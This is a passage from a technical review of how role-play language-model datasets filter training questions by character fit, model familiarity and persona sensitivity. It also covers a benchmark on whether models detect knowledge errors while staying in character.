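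This filter covered only 20,484 of RoleBench's 168,093 examples. The rest are replies to general instructions that the team sampled at random, without checking whether they suited the character. The team also deleted replies in which the model declined to answer. After training on this kind of data, a model playing the Monkey King, from the classical Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, explained how hydrogen peroxide damages the cell walls of bacteria.

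Some refusals remained after the cleaning. When asked to search the web for articles, Colonel Jessep, a Marine officer from a film, replied, "I don't do internet searches, I lead Marines." The paper lists this among its invalid cases, although it is a reasonable in-character refusal.

Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered questions, so their results don't show what discarding 30% of them achieved. They did train one without any questions about characters' lives, and its answers overlapped much less with the reference answers (21.4 against 38.1), which supports including such questions.

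### How TailorRPA finds its questions

Gao and colleagues object to the random choice of general questions in RoleBench and similar datasets. They open with the example of a commercial role-play model that, while playing an average high-school girl, explains how two layers of a computer network relate to each other. They also found that characters rarely drew on their own memories when answering everyday questions. They blame both problems on datasets that don't account for the individual character.

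Their five characters are the members of MyGO!!!!!, a fictional girls' band from a mobile game. The procedure has six steps:

1. GPT-4o condenses each character's fan-wiki page into a profile. A Gemini model divides the game's dialogue into scenes and records what each character did or witnessed, producing about 380 memories per character.
2. A language model writes interview questions from the profiles and scenes. Gemini 1.5 Pro checks whether they are specific, and the team removes ambiguous or factually wrong ones and near-duplicates, leaving 2,641.
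3. For each interview question, the system retrieves the four most similar instructions from about 900,000 in two Chinese datasets for training general chatbots.
4. A judge grades how well each retrieved instruction suits the character.
5. The team samples five fitting questions for every poorly fitting one, then removes low-quality questions by hand.
6. GPT-4.1 answers all the selected questions in character, using the profile, relevant memories and samples of the character's speech.

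Like RoleMRC, the system converts texts into lists of numbers, or vectors, to compare them. Step 3 uses the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The closer the vectors are in direction, the nearer the result is to 1. The idea comes from the psychological theory that people in a new situation recall similar ones from their past. If a character has memories close to a general question, her reply can draw on them. In one memory, for example, Soyo, the bassist, recommends aromatherapy to Taki, the drummer. When asked how to stay focused, the trained model suggested aromatherapy and mentioned rosemary.

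Retrieval by meaning finds related topics, but a question on a related topic can still require knowledge the character lacks. Tomori, the singer, remembers Soyo teaching her to keep a blank face during a card game. One of the paper's test questions gives the rules of a card game and asks her to convert them into pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. Both are about card games, but Tomori has never studied programming.

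### The judge's instructions

The grading step is meant to catch such cases. The judge, a language model, receives the character's profile, the question, and the three memories most similar to the question. Gao and colleagues do not name the model.

The judge follows a prompt with three stages to decide whether the character can answer the question. It first works out what skill the question requires, taking the character's education and identity into account so that it does not underestimate her. It then compares that skill with her profile and checks whether the memories are relevant. Finally, it gives a grade from 1 to 4 and summarises its reasons.

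| Grade | Knowledge and skill required | Character's memories | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Well within her grasp | Useful for the answer | Answers from experience |
| 3 | Within her grasp | No help | Answers from knowledge alone |
| 2 | Possibly beyond her | Partly relevant | May attempt an answer |
| 1 | Completely beyond her | No help | Refuses |

Questions graded 3 or 4 count as normal, and those graded 1 or 2 count as protective, a term borrowed from Character-LLM's protective scenes.

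A request for Taki to compare the love of music to something else scored 4 because she writes songs and remembers a conversation about how a live performance feels. The pseudocode question scored 2. A request for Raana, the guitarist, to explain the main types of artificial intelligence scored 1.

Raana's grade is debatable. Few schoolgirls could properly classify AI systems, but any teenager with a phone today has probably heard of a voice assistant. The scale allows only one grade for the whole question, even though one part is easier than the other.

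The judge also graded randomly sampled questions, which gives an estimate of how often random pairing produces a poor match. The table shows the percentage of questions that received each grade.

| Source and method | Grade 4 | Grade 3 | Grade 2 | Grade 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BELLE, random | 1.4 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 39.4 |
| BELLE, retrieved | 10.4 | 30.4 | 45.6 | 13.7 |
| TigerBot, random | 1.9 | 11.9 | 45.8 | 40.4 |
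| TigerBot, retrieved | 12.0 | 35.8 | 40.6 | 11.7 |

The judge rated about 87% of the random questions as beyond the character. The test used five teenage musicians and two datasets full of technical requests, so the share would probably be lower for OpenCharacter's more varied characters. Retrieval more than tripled the share of fitting questions, but over half of the retrieved questions still did not fit.

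A filter that dropped every question graded 1 or 2 would therefore remove 59% of the questions retrieved from BELLE and 52% of those from TigerBot. The paper does not report how many questions TailorRPA discarded, but the sampling ratio allows an estimate. If the team kept all the normal questions, a share n of those retrieved, and added n/5 as protective ones, it kept 1.2n in total. Since n is 0.41 for BELLE and 0.48 for TigerBot, the team would have removed about 51% and 43% of the retrieved questions. The final training set has 4,318 normal general questions and 843 protective ones.

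The grade affects only which questions enter the training set. GPT-4.1 is instructed to refuse anything beyond the character's knowledge, but its prompt does not include the judge's grade. It might therefore answer a question that the judge graded as impossible for Raana.

### Was it the filter that helped?

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on their data. They tested it on 147 general questions, 100 normal and 47 protective. DeepSeek-V3 scored each reply from 1 to 4 on several measures. On the measure for avoiding hallucination, a reply scores 1 if it directly answers a question the character clearly could not answer, or refuses one she could. It scores 2 if it hesitates and then answers.

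To test parts of the method separately, the team trained two more models. One used randomly sampled general questions instead of the retrieved ones. The other replaced the protective questions with additional normal questions. The questions about the characters' own stories stayed the same, and all three training sets were about the same size.

| Model | Avoiding hallucination | Style | Personality | Use of character's knowledge |
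|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 3.06 | 2.76 | 3.17 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | 3.36 | 2.87 | 3.29 | 2.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random questions | 3.06 | 2.67 | 3.20 | 2.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal questions only | 3.08 | 2.83 | 3.24 | 2.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full TailorRPA | 3.43 | 3.02 | 3.53 | 2.99 |

The full method did best on every measure. Two commercial role-play systems, Xingchen (3.02) and Doubao (2.88), scored lower on avoiding hallucination than the untrained Qwen model did with a prompt. Xingchen had refused accurately in Ditto's test, so a system that handles one set of out-of-persona questions well may do poorly on another.

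The model trained only on normal questions is the closest available test of a strict suitability filter, because its general training questions were all graded 3 or 4. It scored 3.08 for avoiding hallucination, practically the same as the model trained on random questions and the one with no role-play training. It did better than the random-question model on style and use of the character's knowledge. In this experiment, choosing fitting questions made characters somewhat more distinctive but no better at recognising what they should not answer.

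Adding the protective questions raised the score by 0.35 points. If all of the gain came from the 47 protective test questions, their average score rose by about 1.1 points (0.35 × 147/47), roughly the difference between hesitating before an improper answer and giving a slightly unclear refusal. The paper does not report scores by question type, so some of the gain could come from the normal questions.

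When asked about artificial intelligence, Raana's model from the full method answered, "I only know guitar." The version trained on random questions named Siri and AlphaGo. The version trained on normal questions described machines that obey people as phones do, then wondered whether some could play the guitar. DeepSeek-V3 gave the refusal 4 out of 4 for avoiding hallucination and the other two replies 2 each. But the vague reply about guitar-playing machines is believable for a teenager who cares about little except music, so part of the improvement may come from DeepSeek-V3 favoring refusals over partial answers that the character could plausibly give.

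No comparison removes only the judge, so the separate effect of TailorRPA's filter is unmeasured. Training on random questions removed both retrieval and grading, while the judge still chose the questions for the model trained on normal questions. An experiment to isolate the filter would have GPT-4.1 answer the ungraded retrieved questions, more than half of which are poorly matched, and then train a model on the result.

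The random version is also hard to interpret. About 85% of RoleBench's Chinese general questions got a grade of 1 or 2, so a teacher that followed the instruction to refuse should have produced thousands of refusals. A model trained on them should refuse readily, perhaps too often, but this one talked about AlphaGo. GPT-4.1 may have answered many questions the judge thought it should refuse, or the trained model may have refused too much elsewhere, which the scoring also penalises. It is impossible to tell without counts of refusals in the training data and the test results.

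To check the scoring of replies, three people who knew the characters well rated 30 general training examples. Their agreement with each other and DeepSeek-V3 on avoiding hallucination was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.519 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This gives some support to the reply scores, but it doesn't test the judge that graded the questions.

Gao and colleagues also trained five models that each left out one band member. Playing the missing member, these models averaged 3.31 for avoiding hallucination, compared with 3.05 for the untrained model. That is encouraging, but the members are so alike in age and occupation that refusing to write pseudocode suits any of them, and a better test would include a character who should write it. Some scores in this comparison also don't match the paper's main results, so small differences mean little.

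### Why filtering should help

The usual argument for filtering is that the teacher may answer a question that doesn't fit the character badly, and fine-tuning teaches the role-play model to imitate whatever the teacher wrote. If a developer asks what Robert Pascoe, a lighthouse keeper in 1856, thinks of Python, the teacher has to refuse, which suits him, or else invent a reason he would know it or write code, which don't.

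The size of the benefit depends on how often the teacher makes this mistake. Let m be the share of poorly fitting questions, e_p the teacher's error rate on them, and e_f its error rate on fitting ones. An error here is a fabricated detail or a knowledge leak. The share of training examples with an error is

m · e_p + (1 − m) · e_f.

Suppose the teacher gets half of the poorly fitting questions wrong and 5% of the fitting ones. With random questions, m is about 0.87, so roughly 44% of the examples contain an error. With TailorRPA's retrieved questions and no filter, m is about 0.59 for BELLE, and the share of examples with an error falls to 32%. The five-to-one mixture lowers that share to 12.5%, and a strict filter lowers it to 5%.

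Suppose a better teacher also makes errors on only 5% of the poorly fitting questions. The share of bad examples is 5% whatever the mix of questions, and a strict filter mostly removes good refusals. A filter is therefore most useful when the teacher often breaks character.

TailorRPA's teacher seems to have been fairly good at avoiding hallucination. The 30 general examples that people rated averaged 3.84 out of 4 on that measure. At a ratio of five to one, however, only about five of those examples would have been protective, which is too few to estimate how well GPT-4.1 handles poor matches. If it handles them well, that would help explain why the protective questions mattered more than removing other poor matches.

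Filtering also leaves room for more useful examples. In a training set fixed at 5,000 replies, random sampling would use about 4,350 on questions outside the character's background, leaving relatively few examples of how she thinks about things she knows. This may be why the models trained on better-matched questions scored higher for style, though retrieval and grading both contributed to the match.

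### The keeper's questions go through the filter

Pascoe's four questions show the kinds of mistake this filter can catch. Suppose he has a small set of memories, like those of the band members, including a night when the lamp smoked and a Christmas when he wrote to his sister.

The question about trimming the lamp would get a 4, because a lighthouse keeper knows how to do it and the reply can include the personal memory of the smoking lamp. Without that memory, the question would get a 3, which is still high enough to count as normal.

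The request for a computer program would get a 1, because the year in Pascoe's profile is enough for the judge to see that he could not answer it. The filter would remove most such questions, and GPT-4.1 could write the line about the chapel concert for the few that remained.

The question about his sister's name would probably get a 4 as well. Pascoe writes to her every year, so he knows her name, and the memory of the Christmas letter is relevant. But neither the profile nor the memory contains the name. GPT-4.1 would have no reason to refuse a question Pascoe could answer, so it would have to avoid the question or invent something. It might write "Ann", or it might add the drowning.

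The check on interview questions wouldn't help either, because it uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to find vague references, and "What is your sister called?" is clear for a man with one sister. The question would also get a high factualness rating in RoleLLM, for the same reason that a question about Tony Stark's favourite suit is acceptable. Stark owns several suits, so it is reasonable to ask which is his favourite even if the text given to the model never mentions one.

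The question about why Pascoe left the navy assumes something that never happened, so it is hard to grade on TailorRPA's scale, which measures whether he has the knowledge to answer. A judge that missed the words "has never served at sea" might give the question a 4, since people generally know why they left a job. A judge that took them into account would have no obvious grade to give. RoleLLM's filter would rate the question low if GPT-3.5 detected the mistake, as it should with Stark's supposed marriage to Mary Jane. Dropping the question would keep the fall from the rigging out of the training data, but it would also remove a chance to teach Pascoe to correct people.

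### Fit and answerability

TailorRPA's filter tests for fit, which means whether a person like this character would know enough about the topic to reply. The question about the sister needs a separate test for answerability, which means whether the available text contains the facts about the character that a reply must state.

*Is He Extroverted?* (2026) studies a problem close to answerability. Its dataset, based on drama dialogue, labels each response or decision with the relevant traits missing from the character's description, such as whether the character is extroverted. The paper focuses on choices that depend on personality, but a similar check could look for missing names, dates and events.

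The same paper classifies 400 sentences from television scripts that end in a question mark. It puts 61.1% in a fact-seeking group, with "What is the definition of quantum?" and "Where are you from?" as examples. These two questions would fail different tests for Pascoe. He could not define quantum in the modern scientific sense. He knows where he is from, but his profile gives only where he works.

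A question is answerable if the profile, memories and source story together contain every fact about the character that a good reply must state. General knowledge, such as how a wick burns, doesn't have to appear there, because the test of fit covers it. A rule that the whole answer must appear in the profile would reject the question about the lamp.

| Question for Pascoe | Would he know the answer? | Facts about him that the reply must state | Are they in the profile? |
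|---|---|---|---|
| How he trims the lamp | Yes | None | Nothing needed |
| What his sister is called | Yes | Her name | No |
| For a Python program | No | His period or way of life, for a refusal | Yes |
| Why he left the navy | The premise is false | He has never served at sea | Yes |

The two tests give different results for the sister and the Python program. The question about the sister's name fits well but can't be answered from the profile. The request for a program fits poorly, yet the profile contains everything Pascoe needs to refuse convincingly. The profile also contains the facts needed to respond to the navy question, provided the model compares the question's premise with them.

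TailorRPA's distinction between grades 3 and 4 comes close to measuring answerability, because a 4 requires a useful memory. But keeping only questions with a 4 would discard three quarters of the fitting questions. It would also keep the question about the sister's name, because the memory of a Christmas letter is relevant to that question even though it does not contain the answer.

A filter for fit would ask the judge:

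- What knowledge or skill does a direct answer require?
- Would someone of this period, place, education and occupation have it?
- If the character comes from a story, have they learned it by this point?

A filter for answerability would ask:

- Which specific facts about the character would a good reply have to state?
- Where in the profile, memories or source story does each fact appear?
- Does the question assume anything that this text contradicts?

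It would help to make the judge copy out the line that supports each fact. For the sister's name, it could copy only the line about the Christmas letters, and anyone checking would see that the name was missing. For the navy, the relevant line contradicts the question.

Questions that fail the two filters also need different handling. The developer can drop a question that fails on fit, or keep it with an in-character refusal. A refusal doesn't work for a question that fails on answerability, because Pascoe would seem not to know his own sister's name. The developer can instead drop the question, ask the teacher for a reply that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or add the fact to the profile before the teacher writes anything.

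## Measuring fit from inside the model: two filters without a judge

TailorRPA's judge decided whether a question suited a character by reading the question and the profile. A developer can instead take measurements from the model that will be trained. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for ordinary assistants that estimates how familiar a model already is with each training example and discards the unfamiliar ones. *Persona-Pruner* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2026) uses its filter to make small role-play models. It measures how much a persona changes the model's internal activity when the model reads a question. Neither team tested whether its filter reduces character hallucination.

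### Do unfamiliar facts teach a model to make things up?

The familiarity filter is based on the claim that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know makes it hallucinate more. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with short factual questions. The researchers had the model answer each question 170 times and labelled the fact unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then trained copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

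The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it did worse on test questions about other facts. A line fitted to results from throughout training gives the test accuracy in percent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Here k is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered performance slightly more than learning a known one raised it. But when the team stopped training at the point of best performance, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them by then.

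Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge, because training on unknown facts also hurt its answers to quite different kinds of question. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same harm in newer models but explained it differently. They taught a small Qwen model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on facts the model used to know fell by 39 percentage points with realistic names but by no more than 4 with codes. A habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases, so they conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

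Such interference can also be reduced without filtering. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

The disagreement matters for role-play. If training teaches a habit of making things up, an example that invents a sister for Robert Pascoe, the lighthouse keeper, could make the model more likely to invent relatives for other characters. If the harm is interference, the example would mainly disrupt what the model knows about real people with similar names. Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, so their experiments don't cover details invented to fill a gap in a profile.

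Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this idea on long replies. They split the replies in a training set into single claims and checked which ones Qwen3-4B could recall. They then trained the model on three versions of the set, all with the same questions and 302 refusals. When the model could recall all the factual claims in the other replies, 51.8% of the claims in its biographies of real people were correct, compared with 39.5% when it could recall half and 39.1% when it could recall none. The model trained only on claims it could recall also declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the other two declined 13 and 4.

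*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely explanation for why one model refused so much more than the other two, although all three had seen the same number of refusals. It found that models answer unfamiliar questions with the kind of reply that accompanied unfamiliar questions in training. When those training replies were "I don't know", Llama 2 gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When the team attached the same number of "I don't know" replies to random questions, familiarity made no difference. In Becker's all-known set, refusals may have been the main kind of reply paired with missing knowledge.

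Dropping unfamiliar questions gives up this chance to teach refusal. Gekhman and colleagues instead kept them and changed their answers to "I don't know", in a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model. At the best stopping point, the model trained on the original answers got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. The model trained on the changed answers got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined to answer 41.

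### How NOVA scores familiarity

Si and colleagues call their filter NOVA. It scores each training example, a question with its reply, as follows:

1. The model answers the question ten times before any fine-tuning.
2. The system takes the model's internal state at the end of each answer, a long list of numbers, and measures how widely the ten states are spread.
3. A small separate model groups answers that mean the same thing, which it takes to be the case when each implies the other. It then finds the group that best matches the training reply.
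4. The system divides that group's share of the ten answers by the spread from step 2.
5. A quality model, trained on examples that language experts had revised, scores the question and reply. The system averages the example's ranks for familiarity and quality, and keeps the examples with the best average, for instance the top 5%.

Step 2 is the only step that uses the model's internal states. It measures their spread as differential entropy, ½ log det Σ plus a constant, where Σ is the states' covariance matrix. The determinant of Σ grows as the states move apart. In step 4, if six of the ten answers match the training reply, the share is 0.6.

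The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on instructions with replies by GPT-4. The middle column shows the percentage of correct facts in biographies of real people. MT-Bench tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Training examples | Correct facts (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Top 5% for quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Top 5% for familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |
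| Top 5% for both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting for familiarity alone gave the most accurate biographies but badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. This may be because the most familiar examples give the model little practice at open-ended requests. In a related dataset, for example, the most familiar example asked for the opposite of "assured", while the least familiar asked for five songs for a summer party. The most familiar facts weren't the best training material in Gekhman's experiment either. Training only on facts PaLM always got right led to 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for facts it got right some of the time.

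NOVA's advantage over other filters is smaller than the table suggests. Three filters that choose useful or high-quality examples and ignore familiarity achieved more than half of NOVA's improvement, scoring between 46.7% and 47.2% for correct facts with the same amount of data. No comparison model was trained on a random 5%, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes simply from training on less data. But NOVA did not gain accuracy by refusing to answer, as Becker's model partly did. Every model in the comparison answered every request for a biography, and NOVA's biographies contained slightly more facts than those of the model trained on all the data.

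### What familiarity would catch in a character

To use NOVA for Pascoe, a developer would have to put his profile in the prompt before sampling the ten answers. Nobody has tested this, but the scoring rule makes some results predictable.

Suppose the teacher has told the user that Pascoe's sister is called Ann. The ten sampled answers might include three Anns, two Marys and five other names. The training reply then matches only 30% of them, so the example gets a low score. This is an advantage over a judge of fit, which would pass the question. The method can still fail if the model gives the same name most of the time. If nine of the ten answers are Ann, the score is high even though the profile doesn't name the sister.

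A question about Python causes the opposite problem, because the filter measures how familiar a reply is to the model, not whether Pascoe could know its content. If the model writes the same correct code ten times, a training reply with that code looks very familiar, so the filter keeps it despite the knowledge leak. Pascoe's remark about the chapel concert is a good refusal, but it would match none of the ten answers, so the filter would probably discard it.

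A familiarity filter may also make characters dull. When a user asks for a favourite memory, a lively character could give ten different good answers, and NOVA would count the variety as a sign of ignorance. Becker and colleagues found a related side effect with their strictest method, which removes unknown claims from replies. It led the model to refuse 30 of 541 instructions in a general test, most of them for creative writing. Role-play is largely creative writing, so the side effect could be larger there.

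### Persona-Pruner's sensitivity score

Kim and colleagues wanted to run many game characters using fewer computing resources. Their method removes a quarter or half of the units in certain layers of a language model and tries to keep those needed for one persona. To find those units, it needs example questions whose answers depend on the persona.

The persona-sensitivity score finds such questions by comparing the model's internal states. The model reads a question after the target persona's description, then reads the same question after each of several other descriptions. At every layer, the system records the state at the last word or symbol of the prompt. The score is the average distance between the target's state and the others:

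s(q) = (1/Br) Σ_b Σ_j [1 − cos(h_b,j , h_b,target)].

B is the number of layers, r is the number of other personas, and h_b,j is the state at layer b under persona j. The cosine is the similarity measure TailorRPA used for retrieval. A question that the model processes identically under every persona scores 0.

This example uses invented numbers. The model has two layers, and the other personas are a banker and a nurse. The middle columns show the distance, 1 − cos, between Pascoe's state and theirs.

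| Question | Layer 1, banker | Layer 1, nurse | Layer 2, banker | Layer 2, nurse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many days are in a week? | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| How do you trim the lamp? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| What is your sister called? | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Kim and colleagues rank the questions in a general instruction dataset by this score and keep the top 40% for each persona. Llama 3.1 70B then rewrites the existing answers in the persona's voice without changing their content. For Pascoe, this would carry the same risk as OpenCharacter's rewriting, because an answer containing Python would still contain it after being rewritten.

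### Does the sensitivity filter help?

The paper illustrates the filter with a 44-year-old financial analyst. A selected question asks how the stock market works, and a random one asks for a story about a lost bird. The figures beside them, 86.33 and 37.54, are the scores out of 100 that GPT-4o-mini, an LLM judge, gave a small Llama model's replies for how well they showed the analyst's traits. They are not sensitivity scores, though they are easy to mistake for them.

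The same pattern held across ten personas. For each, the team compared the 20 most sensitive questions with 20 random ones. The small model's replies scored an average of 84.86 on the sensitive questions and 60.00 on the random ones, and a larger model's scored 86.66 and 61.91. The filter therefore finds questions that bring out the persona in a model's replies. But the same models answered both sets, so this comparison doesn't show that training on the selected questions makes a model better at playing a character.

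The team came closer to testing that with an ablation, in which they removed parts of the method. The table shows the judge's average mark after the method removed a quarter of the units from the small model's selected layers, with no further training.

| Questions used | Answers rewritten in the persona's voice | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40% for sensitivity | 80.19 | 39.36 |
| Unfiltered | 78.80 | 32.50 |

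Rewriting the answers raised the mark by more than 40 points. With rewritten answers, filtering the questions added only 1.4 points. In a larger test of the method, the standard deviation of the marks was 11.9. If marks vary that much here, the standard error of a difference between two averages of 200 replies is about 1.2 (√2 × 11.9/√200), so the gain could easily be chance. Using the same test questions for both models may make the comparison somewhat more precise.

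The test also favours the filter because Kim and colleagues chose the test questions using the same sensitivity score. They had a second test, based on RoleBench, with the same questions for every character, but they don't report the ablation on it. They left out RoleBench's questions about a character's own world to concentrate on style and tone. No part of the evaluation measures fabricated details or knowledge leaks.

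The score could not detect either failure. The question about Pascoe's sister is highly personal and could easily reach the top 40%, but the formula has no term for whether the profile contains an answer. The score also measures how unusual the model's state is, but not why. A request for Python might score low because the code would be the same for most people, or just as easily score high because a keeper in 1856 would be baffled by it and a present-day banker or nurse would not.

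The fixed cut-off is another weakness. TailorRPA's judge rated only about 13% of random questions as suitable for its teenage musicians. If that judgement is right, at least two thirds of the questions kept by a filter that keeps 40% would be unsuitable, even if it ranked every suitable question at the top.

### Cost, transparency and blind spots

Persona sensitivity takes the least compute per question of the three approaches, because the model only has to process the prompt. A developer can store the states for the comparison personas and reuse them for every new character. An LLM judge has to generate a grade and its reasons for every pair. NOVA needs ten full answers per question, or about 520,000 for a dataset of 52,000 questions, and would need them again for each character. Persona sensitivity and NOVA both require access to the model's states, which commercial services rarely provide.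 NOVA's scores also become outdated when the developer changes the base model, whereas a judge's grades can still be used.

A judge's written reasons let a developer check a grade against the profile. NOVA's sampled answers are almost as useful, because anyone can see the problem when ten answers give the sister seven different names. A sensitivity score of 0.18 doesn't show a developer what the problem is.

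The table shows what each filter would probably do with examples a teacher might write for Pascoe. These are predictions based on how the filters work, not test results.

| Question and training reply | Judge of fit | NOVA, given the profile | Persona sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming the lamp; a correct method | Keep | Keep, if the sampled answers agree | Keep |
| The sister's name; "Ann", who drowned | Keep | Drop | Keep |
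| Python; working code | Drop | Keep | Uncertain |
| Python; the chapel concert | Drop, unless saved to teach refusal | Drop | Uncertain |
| Leaving the navy; a fall from the rigging | Drop, if it notices the false premise | Drop, unless the sampled answers repeat the story | Keep |

The judge and NOVA make different mistakes, so a developer could use both. The judge would first remove questions about things the character could not know. The model would then answer each remaining question ten times, and disagreement among the answers about a name or an event would reveal a detail that the profile lacks. In TailorRPA's data, fewer than half of the retrieved questions passed the judge, so this order would also avoid more than half of the sampling.

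## How well a language model judges what a character would not know: RoleKE-Bench

A suitability filter that uses an LLM judge repeats the judge's mistakes, and Gao and colleagues did not report a human check of the grades from TailorRPA's judge.

RoleKE-Bench provides indirect evidence on such mistakes by testing whether a model notices errors in a question while playing a character. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Zhang who studied overheard speech, describe the benchmark in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*.

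### One memory, two false questions

The benchmark uses the nine characters from Character-LLM, including Isaac Newton. The team divided each character's Wikipedia article into passages, and GPT-4o turned these into short first-person memories, such as Newton's of taking his degree at Cambridge in August 1665. GPT-4o then changed one detail of each memory in two ways:

- A known knowledge error is a mistake the character should be able to correct. Newton's degree moves to 1663.
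- An unknown knowledge error brings in something the character could never have heard of. Newton's degree now comes from Tsinghua, a Chinese university founded in 1911.

To add variety, each unknown error had to draw on one of two topics picked at random from 361 academic fields. GPT-4o rewrote every false memory as a yes-or-no question. Three people checked the results, and the team kept a pair of questions only if all three approved both. This left 495 pairs, or 990 questions.

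Suppose the character is Robert Pascoe, a lighthouse keeper who writes to his sister every Christmas. A question about whether he writes to his brother contains a known error, and a question about whether he emails his sister contains an unknown error. A model that misses the known error is likely to fabricate a detail, and a model that misses the unknown error is likely to produce a knowledge leak.

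The memories cover events, relationships, attitudes and identity, categories based on a psychological theory of autobiographical memory. The table shows how often GPT-4o caught the errors.

| Type of memory | Pairs of questions | Known errors caught (%) | Unknown errors caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 300 | 39.3 | 54.6 |
| Relationships | 56 | 43.5 | 69.1 |
| Attitudes | 70 | 51.4 | 24.3 |
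| Identity | 69 | 58.9 | 56.5 |

Models had the most trouble spotting things a character would not know when the question was about attitudes. The team suggests that models asked for an opinion focus on giving one and miss the concept that is foreign to the character.

### What the models missed

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, including five built for role-play. DeepSeek-V2, one of the 21, also scored all the replies. It counted a known error as caught only if the reply corrected it and gave the true memory, and an unknown error only if the character showed confusion or curiosity.

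| Model | Known errors caught (%) | Unknown errors caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 52.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 43.1 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.0 | 58.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8 | 25.3 |
| CharacterGLM (built for role-play) | 17.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 14.8 | 30.2 |

These averages weight each type of memory by its number of questions. The paper reports different averages for several models. Its average of 60.4% for DeepSeek-R1 on known errors can't be right, because it is higher than the model's score on each of the four types.

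All 21 models detected more unknown errors than known ones. To find out why, the team compared Llama 3 8B's internal states after it processed correct questions and both kinds of false one. The states for known errors overlapped heavily with those for correct questions, while the states for unknown errors were easier to distinguish from them. This evidence is only suggestive because the comparison relies on a two-dimensional picture of much more complex data. If the pattern holds, a filter that uses internal states, such as Persona-Pruner's, may not detect that a question about Pascoe's navy days is false.

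The scores for unknown errors probably understate how well the models detected them. When a user asked Martin Luther King Jr. whether he was the son of the creator of the Python programming language, Llama 3 8B denied it and named his real father. The paper counts this as a failure because King showed no surprise at the mention of Python. Under the scoring prompt, a character also fails by explaining that something is "beyond my era". That standard is fair for acting, but a filter would only need to detect that the question doesn't suit King.

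### How a missed error reaches the training data

Many developers have language models write both the training questions and the replies. In one of the paper's examples, the question assumes that Newton built the first practical refracting microscope, and GPT-3.5, playing Newton, agrees that he had a hand in it. Fine-tuning a model on that exchange makes it more likely to repeat the false claim. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking model-written data before training on it. They did not train a model on flawed data, so the size of the harm is unknown.

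Known errors are the bigger problem for a filter because their topic suits the character. Newton worked on optics, so a judge that checks only the topic would keep the question.

### Recalling first, then doubting

The team's remedy makes the model prepare before it replies:

1. The model writes a short account, in character, of who it is.
2. It recalls three true memories related to the question, without answering it.
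3. The system searches the character's Wikipedia article for passages similar to those memories.
4. The model voices its doubts about the question. The prompt describes the questioner as "malicious" and encourages it to look for conflicts with the character's memories or era.
5. It answers with all this material in its prompt, along with some example answers.

The search starts from the memories because a false claim in the question can misdirect it. One question contained the false claim that Karl Amenda taught Beethoven the violin and viola. His teacher was a relative, Franz Rovantini. Llama 3 8B named a third man after an ordinary search based on the question, but named Rovantini with the full method.

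The table shows the percentage of errors caught with each kind of help.

| Help given | GPT-3.5: known | GPT-3.5: unknown | Llama 3 8B: known | Llama 3 8B: unknown | Qwen2-7B: known | Qwen2-7B: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 25.3 | 27.0 | 58.2 | 14.8 | 30.2 |
| Example answers | 26.3 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 79.0 | 20.2 | 62.0 |
| Retrieved passages | 47.1 | 28.5 | 49.5 | 66.1 | 46.1 | 41.0 |
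| Examples and passages | 64.0 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 88.9 | 34.3 | 76.4 |
| Full method | 74.1 | 85.9 | 64.9 | 91.3 | 62.6 | 81.4 |

Much of the full method's gain comes from its examples and passages. Adding recollection and doubt to these raised scores by 10 to 28 points on known errors but only 2 to 5 on unknown ones. The examples alone raised GPT-3.5's score on unknown errors by 36 points without telling it anything new about the character. This suggests that part of the model's problem was not replying in the expected way, rather than failing to notice the errors. Detecting known errors required facts about the character. Telling the models to think step by step made little difference to either score.

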